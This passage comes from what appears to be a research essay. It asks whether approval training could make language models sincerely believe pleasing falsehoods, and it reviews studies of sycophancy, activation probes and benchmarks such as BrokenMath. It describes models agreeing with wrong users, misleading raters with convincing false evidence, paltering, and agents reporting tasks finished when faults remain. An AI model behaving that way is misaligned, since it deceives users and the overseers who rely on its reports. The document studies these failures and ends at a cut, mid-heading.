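Von Hippel and Trivers published their theory alongside comments from other researchers, many of them critical. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, points out that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so self-deception can hardly make them better liars. This objection is mostly about the word "lying", because the theory can be restated as an explanation of why people sincerely say false things that benefit them.

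Vrij's other, more serious objection is that the available research contradicts von Hippel and Trivers's assumption that people are good at detecting lies. In laboratory tests, people generally do only slightly better than chance. If liars rarely get caught, d₁ is close to d₂ and conviction can help only a little. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory tests may understate people's ability to detect lies, since the people we want to deceive in ordinary life include spouses, professional recruiters and loan officers. That is plausible, but the experiments on persuasion did not measure how much more often such people catch a liar than a believer.

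*Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) argues that natural selection should have favoured audiences who resist claims inflated by self-deception. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, also criticise von Hippel and Trivers for neglecting credibility. If buyers know that car sellers convince themselves their cars are sound, a seller's sincerity is poor evidence about the car. A sensible buyer would then ask for an inspection, and the seller's belief would not make the car more likely to pass. Conviction should therefore help most when the audience has no other way to check the claim.

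McKay and his co-authors prefer the self-signalling account, in which people signal to themselves, partly because it allows for self-deceivers who don't seem to believe what they say.

People may also be overconfident for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as to protect their self-image or reduce anxiety about the future. Half the participants in each of Schwardmann and van der Weele's groups were in the top two, so an accurate group would have put the probability of being there at 50% on average. The control group in the main experiment put it at 57.8% without expecting to persuade anyone, so most of the contestants' overconfidence was probably there before they expected to persuade anyone. Von Hippel and Trivers could answer that people are already overconfident because they constantly have to impress others in daily life. A two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys, which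 Scientific American also describes, gives this answer some support. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular but did not have better mental health or become better athletes. Boys who overrated their intelligence did not become more popular.

Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?*, doubts that these biases exist to aid deception. He attributes them to a natural tendency to think well of ourselves, a tendency to reason in favour of what we already think, and our lack of access to our unconscious minds. He adds that biased beliefs can make it harder to get a message across. A general tendency to think well of oneself would not explain the difference between contestants and controls in the experiments, since it would affect both groups alike. But a debater who is told which side to defend may simply start reasoning from that position, as Mercier would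 expect.

Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, suggests that people deceive better by not caring about the truth. This indifference, which Frankfurt also describes, has many of the advantages of believing the claim. A car seller who has never wondered about the gearbox doesn't have to keep a lie consistent or hide that he knows about a fault. He also hasn't formed a false belief that would lead him to trust the car on a mountain road. Conviction is more persuasive than indifference only if the audience can tell that the speaker doesn't care, or if belief makes him argue better. Schwardmann and van der Weele compared more confident people with less confident ones, but did not include speakers who had no view about how they had done.

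### What does not depend on being human

The theory has two requirements. First, some process must favour speakers who persuade, such as evolution, a career in sales or the training of a machine. Second, either knowing that a claim is false must change how the speaker presents it, in a way the audience penalises, or pretending must use up something the speaker needs. The theory does not require human signs of lying such as sweating, fidgeting and hesitation, which come from having a body, being afraid of getting caught and being able to keep only so much in mind at once. Nor does it require retribution, which depends on other people remembering who lied to them and caring whether it was deliberate.

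Harnad (2011) asks why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others. He thinks that if we were only machines for surviving and reproducing, there would be no problem of self-deception to solve, and that consciousness is what needs explaining. But whether a robot would benefit from a false belief depends on how it works. If knowing the truth made its false statements hesitant or inconsistent, selection for persuasive statements could favour a robot that didn't know it. The robot would gain nothing from the false belief if it could keep what it knew from affecting what it said. As Pinker notes, selection acts only on behaviour, whatever internal process produces it, so it would equally favour any other change that made the robot sound sure.

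Most of the evidence that private confidence directly affects listeners comes from interviews in which they could see the speaker's face. The essays about Mark are the main sign that it can also affect readers through writing alone, but the writers who believed what they wrote had also seen more evidence for it.

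## Whether training for approval could change what a model believes

Trivers's theory needs some process that favours persuasive speakers, and approval training is such a process. It strengthens whatever led to a well-rated answer, which might include a false belief. The argument that it could make a model believe what people like to hear has four premises:

1. Training makes answers more likely if raters approve of them.
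2. Raters approve more of a claim when the model makes it consistently and with conviction.
3. A model that represents the claim as true can do this more easily than one that keeps track of both the truth and a pretence.
4. Training can get a model into that state.

The first premise is close to a description of how the training works. Most of the doubt concerns the last two.

### How approval changes the odds of an answer

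Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of approval training. It has two aims, which are to earn a high reward and to keep the model's responses close to what they were before. A number β sets how much closeness matters. The best possible trade-off is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the model gave response y to prompt x before training, π(y | x) is the probability afterwards, and r(x, y) is the reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training reweights the responses that the model already gave, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. (Shapira and colleagues multiply the reward by β instead of dividing, so their β is 1 divided by this one.)

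Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. Agreeing earns 1 more point of reward than correcting, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39, from 0.3 : 0.7 to 2.22 : 0.7, so the model now agrees about 76% of the time.

If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, the same training would raise this to 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident whatever the user thinks should therefore change very little. But this protection depends on how strongly developers train for approval. With β at 0.1, the rate would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

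The formula covers prompts, responses and rewards but not the network that produces the responses, so it can't show what the network believes. It fits equally well whether the network agrees with the user 76% of the time because it has become unsure which city is the capital, or because it humours the user while certain that the capital is Canberra.

Approval also often favours the truth. To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

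According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI launched an overly flattering update to GPT-4o because users' positive ratings in trials outweighed some testers' concern that the model seemed slightly "off".

### Agreement before approval training

Approval may not be what makes models give in to people if they already do so before anyone has rated their answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested this in *Not Just RLHF* by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with their finished versions in four families of small models. They used multiple-choice questions that both versions answered correctly with high confidence, and added arguments written by three other models for a wrong answer. The base models switched to the wrong answer at least as often as the finished ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one condition, where the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier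 turns, the base version of Qwen switched on 92.0% of questions and the finished version on 37.9%.

This result is less surprising given that a base model predicts how a text continues. A text in which three sources argue for answer A, followed by "The correct answer is (", will probably continue with A. Predicting this doesn't require a desire to please anyone. It is also unclear how far the result extends to cases where a single user states an opinion.

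Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested the same four model families, plus a fifth, using cues such as a suggested answer or a misleading example. Four of the five base models switched answers less than 5% as often as their finished versions. The exception was again Qwen, whose developers had used finished models to write some of its pretraining text.

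Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two kinds of behaviour. The first is deferring to a claim that comes before the question. Every base model they tested did this to some degree, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The second is dropping an answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with later training dropped them more often.

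That still does not show that approval training in particular is responsible, because the second behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences, and preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons. But many of the example answers were written by other models that had gone through approval training, so the models tested may have picked up people's preferences indirectly by imitating those answers.

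The strongest evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy comes from an experiment that reversed the preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During this preference stage, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a tiny one the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

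The training pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to a user. But the large Qwen model happened to be far more sycophantic than the tiny one, and the trait carried over through answers on unrelated subjects. Preference training therefore had a large effect in this case, but the effect did not come from anyone approving of agreement.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much wider range of models, testing 30 on moral questions across 741 saved stages of training. Most models yielded to users before any later training began. Later training typically changed the rate at which models yielded by about 11 percentage points, raising it in some and lowering it in others. It had much more influence on which questions a model yielded on than on how often it yielded.

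The first premise fits these results only as a claim that approval training amplifies a tendency to agree. The tendency is often there before that training, which can also weaken it. Self-deception requires a motive or something that works like one, but a tendency that a model picked up by predicting text is closer to an unmotivated error.

### What raters reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for the second premise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now well out of date. They trained the models for approval on answering questions about long passages or writing short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the training, the judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although its accuracy had barely improved. The share of wrong answers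 they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Some of these results fit the premise well. Before the training, a model might begin by defending answer A and end up defending B, which revealed the error. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, but its made-up evidence was also more convincing, and the study did not measure how much each change contributed. The programs won approval in a way that had nothing to do with conviction, by becoming harder to read while still passing the simple tests that the judges wrote.

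Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that could almost perfectly identify faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. On their own models, the probe did little better than guessing. Those models may not have registered their errors, or may have registered them in a form that a probe built to detect sabotage would miss. The experiment therefore shows that approval training can make a model more convincing when it is wrong, but not what the model believed.

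Conviction does not impress a rater who knows the answer, which probably helps to explain why reward models favoured correction on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts. The premise therefore applies only to claims that raters cannot easily check, but those are also the claims on which a false belief would be hardest to discover.

### Whether believing is easier than pretending

For people, the third premise rests on the difficulty of lying, but most of what makes lying difficult for people does not apply to language models. A model can't give itself away by blushing. It does about as much computation per token when it writes a falsehood as when it writes the truth, so a listener has no strain to notice. It also doesn't have to remember its story as a human liar does, because it can look back at everything it has said in the conversation.

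Raters do have other ways of catching a pretence, such as asking follow-up questions. If a pretending model has a 2% chance of revealing the truth in each answer, a rater who asks 20 questions has a 33% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98²⁰). The prompted Llama in Slocum and colleagues' experiments revealed the truth when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text.

Follow-up questions can also expose a false belief that a model holds sincerely. A model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital would still have trouble when the rater asked which city the parliament is in. Sincere belief helps a model when questions test whether its answers are consistent, but it doesn't help, and may hurt, when they test whether the answers are accurate.

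Raters may also read a model's visible reasoning. If the model writes there that the tests failed but that the user wants to hear they passed, its answer will probably score badly. Training could then make the model stop noticing that the tests failed, or just stop writing it down, which seems easier. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar worry about the training they ran.

A more serious objection is that the premise compares conviction only with pretence, when a model could also be indifferent. If it asserts whatever tends to win approval and keeps to it because the assertion is already in the conversation, it has no conflicting view of the facts to hide. Dunning made this point about people, and it may apply even better to models because the transcript keeps a record of what they have said. The best reply is that a model can be indifferent when it merely asserts something, but not when it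 has to carry out a long task that depends on the facts. An agent that tells its user a database is ready and then has to build something on top of it needs some view of whether the database is ready. If the database is not ready, the agent either has an accurate view to conceal or believes its own false claim.

On present evidence, the third premise is plausible for long conversations and tasks in which raters check for consistency, but there is little reason to accept it when raters see only a single short answer.

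### Which beliefs approval could favour

Even if believing is easier, training for approval can only instil a belief if there is one that would win approval. Shapira and colleagues observe that raters who like agreement favour whichever side of a debate the user is on, so the same bias can reward opposite answers to the same question. This seems to have an important consequence for belief, which the paper does not discuss.

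For ordinary sycophancy, approval training should favour a rule about how to answer over a false belief about the world, because no single belief will please users who disagree with each other. If half of a model's users thought the capital of Australia was Sydney and the other half thought it was Melbourne, the model would please only the first half by coming to believe it was Sydney. It could please all of them by agreeing with each user, and it could do so while still believing that the capital is Canberra.

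One way round this is that the belief could belong to the instance, forming afresh in each conversation. Training would then favour gullibility. A gullible model would sincerely believe the answer is Sydney while talking to one user and Melbourne while talking to the next. Base models tend to give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, which looks like a possible starting point for this gullibility.

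Yao and colleagues' results are evidence against gullibility, at least in some models. Someone who treats another's opinion as evidence should give up a shaky answer more readily than a firm one. The models did this when the sentence "I think the answer is X" came before the question. When it came after they had answered, several gave up their firmest answers nearly as often as their weakest, and OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance. A model that believed every user was almost infallible would do the same, but that belief wouldn't easily explain why the sentence had so much less effect when it came first. Qwen2.5, by contrast, gave up nearly all its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, which is more like being persuaded.

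The argument is stronger for claims that nearly everyone wants to hear, such as "I finished the task" or "I checked every source." A model that was always inclined to believe such things about its own work would please almost every rater, so a stable false belief could win approval. Again, this is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies tested it.

Training could give a model a permanent bias, so that it needs less evidence to conclude that it has finished a task than to conclude that it hasn't. This would be a bias rather than a single fixed belief, because "I finished the task" is a different claim in every conversation and is often true. The bias closely resembles the uneven demand for evidence in Mele's account of self-deception.

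When most raters share a misconception, their approval also consistently favors it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score such answers higher. This would be a candidate for self-deception only if the language model had learned the truth in pretraining and training for approval then changed its belief.

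### What holds a belief in place

Approval training starts with a network that already knows a great deal, and it would have to change some of that knowledge with little direct pressure to do so. Knowing that Canberra is Australia's capital helps a model answer quiz questions, plan trips and explain Australian history, so a model that lost this knowledge would do worse at all three. Pinker's thermometer illustrates the same problem.

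The penalty for moving away from the original model adds to this pressure. A model that changes its belief about the capital of Australia departs from its old responses wherever the subject comes up, so it incurs a larger penalty than one that only changes what it tells mistaken users. But the penalty applies only to the prompts that developers use in training, so it does little to protect knowledge that those prompts don't involve.

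Changing what a model reports may also require a smaller adjustment to the network than changing what it believes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Facts stayed in the same places in the network, and the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones remained very similar. This suggests that models usually keep most of their knowledge. But some representations of knowledge did change, and the comparison covers post-training in general, so it cannot rule out that training for approval changes particular beliefs.

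Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a model can yield to other models' wrong arguments without any change to the parts of the network that usually hold facts. They ran Llama on a question with and without those arguments, then copied activations from the run without them into the run with them, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 18 of 32 or later restored about 96% of the probability that the correct answer had lost, so the arguments had taken effect by that point. The loss came from the attention components, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text. The components that usually supply facts had no measurable effect. However, the experiment tested pressure in a prompt, and a belief that training had put into the weights might look different.

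These obstacles are serious for a belief about Canberra but much weaker for the belief "I finished the task". Pretraining gives a model no knowledge of what it did ten minutes ago, so there is no stored fact to overwrite. The reweighting formula also requires only that the model already reaches the approved conclusion some of the time.

That condition is easy to meet. Smolin and Wilder found that instances of one network can form different opinions on the same evidence. Suppose an agent has to fix ten faults and has fixed nine. In some runs it concludes that the tenth remains and says so. In others it convinces itself that the tenth was never part of the job and sincerely reports that it has finished. If raters prefer the second report, training will strengthen the reasoning that led to it, even though the agent never lied. Training would also strengthen runs in which the agent knew about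 the tenth fault and kept quiet, and the formula gives no reason to expect one result more than the other.

Developers can remove much of this incentive by checking the work itself. An agent that wrongly believes it has fixed every fault will stop too early, and it will receive less reward if that reward depends on a program that tests for every fault. The incentive remains where nobody tests the result and no later step depends on it, such as when a model says it read a long report carefully before summarising it.

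## Whether models that agree with a falsehood register the error

Approval training strengthens an agreeable answer in the same way whether or not the model believes it. To find out whether models believe their agreeable answers, researchers have compared those answers with a separate measure of what the models take to be true. Most conclude that the models had the truth available but gave a different answer.

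### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues used a simulated online shop. The customer sees three products with their prices and asks which has a certain feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave. The assistant has a table of features that the customer can't see. In this table, the researchers marked the feature as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They chose the cheapest product because a "yes" there would please the customer most. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, giving 3,600 conversations per model.

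They ran these on Meta's Llama-3-8B before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, the trained model told the customer that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the table did not specify whether the cheapest one did. The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way.

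Liang and colleagues think the training left the model "uncommitted" to reporting the truth, not confused about it. They base this partly on asking the model, in a multiple-choice question, whether it believed the product had the feature. They took the probability of the answer "yes" as its degree of belief. Even when this probability was low, the model claimed that the product had the feature much more often after training than before.

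That is good evidence against confusion when the table listed the feature as missing, since the model only had to read the entry. It is weaker evidence when the table had no entry for the feature, because the question allowed only "yes" or "no". A model with no view still had to pick an answer, so the resulting number may not measure a belief.

The table still affected the trained model's answers, though much less than before. The model claimed the feature 30 percentage points less often when the feature was missing than when it was present, whereas a model that ignored the table would have claimed it equally often in all three cases.

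The training also increased paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Someone who palters has to know which statements are true, so this would fit override better than indifference. However, an AI judge decided which replies counted as paltering, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

### An index of indifference

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. Each statement has a degree of belief p, between 0 and 1, and a claim y, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two:

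r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it answers yes, yes, no, no, then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and r is about 0.99. The index is 0.01, so the claims follow the beliefs almost perfectly. If it answers yes, yes, yes, no, then r falls to about 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would answer no, no, yes, yes and also score 0.01, because r would be −0.99 and the index ignores the sign. Liang and colleagues therefore check the sign separately to distinguish a model that lies from an honest one.

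The index can also distinguish conviction from indifference, provided that p measures belief. If the model had come to believe the third statement, with its belief rising from 0.2 to 0.8, answering yes, yes, yes, no would again give an index of about 0.01. In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training, the opposite of what we would expect if the model had come to believe its own sales claims.

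But the index can't distinguish indifference from selective lying. A model that keeps track of the truth, but reports it only when it is welcome and otherwise says something false, could also answer yes, yes, yes, no and score 0.35. A model that says yes to everything is about as indifferent as it could be, but it has no score because the correlation is undefined.

High scores can also come from the choice of questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.987 on scenarios in which the assistant knew of a drawback, such as the risks of an investment fund. The drawback was real in every scenario, so a competent model would believe nearly all the statements it was asked about. If its beliefs hardly vary, they can't correlate with anything, and the index will be close to 1 even if the model cares about the truth.

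### The same heads with and without a user

Pandey looked inside the network for signs that it registers the error. Language models process text in a stack of layers, each with multiple attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Google's small Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and models with about 70 billion parameters can have over 5,000.

Pandey gave twelve open models from five developers two types of prompt about trivia questions. In one, a user said what they believed the answer was and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model had to say whether a statement was true or false, without seeing a user's opinion. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output differed between right and wrong answers, then compared the heads with the largest differences on each type of prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both types,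 where about one would be expected by chance. In Llama-3.3-70B, 51 of the top 72 were the same. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. After this change, the model agreed with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway.

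The experiment does show that Gemma-2-2B relies on these heads to resist a mistaken user. This partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, which requires a belief to affect what the model does. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cases where the model gives in, because Pandey averaged over all the prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma-2-2B normally resisted on 72% of them. The average would still show a signal that was strong when the model resisted but weak or absent when it agreed.

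The heads might also be preparing the answer "no" instead of registering an error, since "no" or "false" is the right reply to a wrong answer in both kinds of prompt. When Pandey translated the shared signal into words, one end corresponded to words like "neither" and "none", and the other to "yup" and "agreed". Pandey's results on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, partly answer this objection. Agreement and disagreement on these used many of the same heads, but the signal pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. A general signal for "yes" or "no" ought to have pointed in a similar direction in both cases.

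Results from other models are less consistent. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user in the test, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy at judging statements stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, so the test gives no sign that it knew the answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, silencing the shared heads had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to large networks having several routes for the same information. Pandey did get an effect by removing the signal's direction from the activations, but notes that nobody checked whether this damaged the model in other ways.

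Pandey's most useful evidence on approval training comes from comparing models before and after it. Meta's later training of Llama 3.3 reduced agreement with wrong users from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51. The preference training that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B made it 3.6 times as sycophantic, but again left the pattern of heads almost unchanged. If training had made Zephyr believe its users, one might expect the signal that they were wrong to weaken.

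Pandey lists other limits. The experiments covered only single user messages, not long conversations, and only open models, because outsiders can't inspect the networks of closed ones. A probe trained on sycophancy prompts also worked only moderately well at recognising factual falsehoods, and barely worked in the smallest model.

### An error that never comes up

A model that overrides its knowledge would presumably reach the right answer and then abandon it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point where this happens. They gave seven models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each preceded by a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

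The average overstates how often a model abandoned a correct answer, because it includes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway and because three of the seven models had only been pretrained. One of those three, Falcon 7B, answered less than 4% of the questions correctly when the user also described their expertise, and agreed with the user about 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tracked the model's decision with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into an answer as if the network had stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no option had much of a lead in the first ten layers. The correct answer then pulled ahead when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer took over at around layer 19 and the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer."

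The network had the knowledge in its weights, but in these runs it never came to favour the right answer. There was therefore little to overrule, so this isn't an override in the obvious sense, despite the paper's title. This doesn't contradict Pandey, since a model could register that "B" is wrong without having worked out that the answer is C. The logit lens can also miss information that doesn't yet look like an answer.

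Wang and colleagues then copied activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it. This reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36 points, and the reverse swap caused sycophancy where there had been none. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer, where the answer is more or less fixed. Copying activations there is close to copying the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence about how the model arrived at it.

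The experiments that varied who held the opinion are more informative about belief. If a model treats a user's opinion as evidence, an expert should persuade it more than a beginner. Llama sided with self-described experts 46% of the time and with beginners 49%, and the level of expertise made little difference in any of the seven models. Whether the opinion belonged to the user did matter. When the prompt described an expert in the third person instead, Llama's agreement fell from 46% to 35%. An expert's opinion is equally good evidence whether or not the expert is the one asking, so this looks more like deference to the user than persuasion. However, models this small may just be bad at weighing expertise.

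*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified attention heads that promote agreement with the user. Removing them substantially reduces sycophancy and leaves factual accuracy largely intact. Removing Pandey's heads from Gemma-2-2B increased sycophancy, so one set of heads may carry the user's opinion and another the objection to it. *Tracing mechanisms* also found that when the user just asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the model's original correct answer and promotes a new one. This is closer to the usual idea of an override, because the model has already given the right answer in the conversation.

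Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy to the dominant pattern in a single matrix of weights. In ten of eleven open models, weakening that pattern reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening it made the models more sycophantic on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights. Noël interprets this as a tension between truthfulness and compliance. The result supports the view that a model's deference can change while its knowledge stays the same, though an edit that restored the model's access to a fact would also reduce sycophancy.

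### The hypocrisy gap

Experiments so far have mostly examined the network just before it answers. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, also examined it while it was explaining itself. They trained a probe on neutral questions about whether a claim was correct, then applied it to three small models. T is the probe's reading when a model is asked neutrally about the correct answer, and F is its average reading while the model writes an explanation for a user who has asserted a wrong one. The gap is T − F, with both on the same scale. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model knows the truth but is arguing for something else.

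They measured how well the gap detects sycophancy using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply has a larger gap than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The gap scored 0.73 for Gemma-2B, 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B. Restricting the test to cases where the probe indicated that the model knew the truth made little difference. Shiromani and colleagues got above 0.9 in two other models by adapting their method to the same sort of sycophancy data, but they warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks.

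T, the part meant to measure knowledge, contributes almost nothing to even these modest scores. On its own, T scored between 0.49 and 0.58. F scored 0.24 for Gemma and 0.36 for Llama, which is below chance because low values of F go with sycophancy. With its direction reversed, F scores 0.76 and 0.64, so in both models it does better alone than the gap does.

The low values of F mean that Gemma's activations looked more like its reaction to a false claim when it argued for a wrong answer than when it corrected the user. If the user had convinced it, its activations should have looked more like its reaction to a true claim. This is some evidence for override in one small model, if the probe detects truth. Shiromani and colleagues caution that their score isn't a measure of belief in the philosophical sense.

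### Agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood

If a user persuades a model of a falsehood, the model's internal state should be much the same as when it agrees with a user who is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using questions about simple facts and arithmetic, such as 18 − 12. They kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody had offered an opinion. In Qwen3-30B, agreement with a right answer and agreement with a wrong one looked almost identical in the early layers, but by layer 25 the directions that represented them were nearly unrelated. Adding one of these directions to the model's activations could also make it agree with wrong answers more often, with little effect on its agreement with right ones.

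The examples weaken what looks like strong evidence against conviction. Without interference, the model almost never agreed with a wrong user on these questions, so the replies used to represent sycophancy can't have been typical of what it would have written itself. A network may well register a mistake when it processes a reply containing "I think 18 − 12 = 5", but that doesn't tell us what it registers when it generates the agreement itself.

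Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used replies that the models had written themselves. In each conversation, the assistant had corrected a false claim or stayed neutral about an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers trained one probe to recognise giving in on facts and another to recognise giving in on opinions, then tested each on the other type. In Gemma-3-12B the probes still worked well, scoring 0.87 and 0.91 (0.5 is chance). In Llama-3.1-8B their scores fell from over 0.9 on the type they were trained on to 0.70 and 0.61 on the other.

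When a model gives in about a matter of taste, there is no factual error to register. If giving in on a fact looks the same inside Gemma-3-12B, the probe is probably detecting deference rather than a conflict with the truth. That would be consistent with indifference to the truth, although an error signal could exist elsewhere in the network. In Llama, whether a fact is at stake seems to matter more. Baez and colleagues tried to match the factual and taste conversations for things like length and phrasing, but acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

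Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by motive instead. They told a model to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the character 57.8% of the time, while a probe on the activations did so perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probe may have detected the differences between the instructions, however. When the researchers removed the instructions and varied only the social situation, a probe still reached 96.7%, but it may have detected differences between the situations. Jain and colleagues show that very similar replies can come from different internal states, which is a good reason not to assume that every sycophantic model registers the error and agrees anyway.

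### Asking for the opposite proof

Studies of sycophancy rarely consider whether the model might be sincere, but Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) try to rule this out in *BrokenMath*. They collected 501 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025 and altered each one to call for a proof of something false. In one original problem, the task is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. Of the eleven models they tested, all now superseded, GPT-5 tried to prove the falsehood least often (28.5%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often (70.1%).

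A model might try to prove a false statement because it believes the statement is true. To test this, Petrov and colleagues asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement. It tried in 97.7% of cases and misunderstood the problem in the rest. They conclude that the model does whatever the prompt asks, regardless of the statement, and call this clear evidence of sycophancy.

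The check makes it unlikely that Qwen3-4B came to the problems already convinced that the false statements were true, since it should then sometimes have objected to proving the opposite. But it could still have formed a belief after reading each prompt. Exercises that begin "Prove that" are nearly always about true statements, so the wording is evidence that the statement is true. One instance might reasonably conclude that the difference in area is 40, and another, given the opposite prompt, that it isn't, and both would be sincere.

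The check also doesn't show that the model knew which statement was true. Petrov and colleagues counted attempts at a disproof whether or not they succeeded, and Qwen3-4B could solve only about a third of the original problems. If it had no idea whether a statement was true, it might have tried to prove either version out of a habit of following instructions.

Other results in the paper suggest that models often accept a false premise without checking it. GPT-5 tried to prove 20.8% of the false statements when it had solved the original proof problem, and 47.2% when it hadn't. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.4 percentage points when the prompt included an instruction to check whether the problem was correct before starting, so it could evidently find many of the errors but hadn't looked for them without the instruction. A model that accepts a premise without checking it has not registered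 an error, so it has no judgment of its own to override, and it may not have formed a belief about the premise either.

A tendency to please users also can't fully explain why models agree with falsehoods. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have come up with the false theorem itself. GPT-5 was largely unaffected, but the weaker models became up to 15.6 points more likely to try to prove it.

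### Where these experiments would miss a conviction

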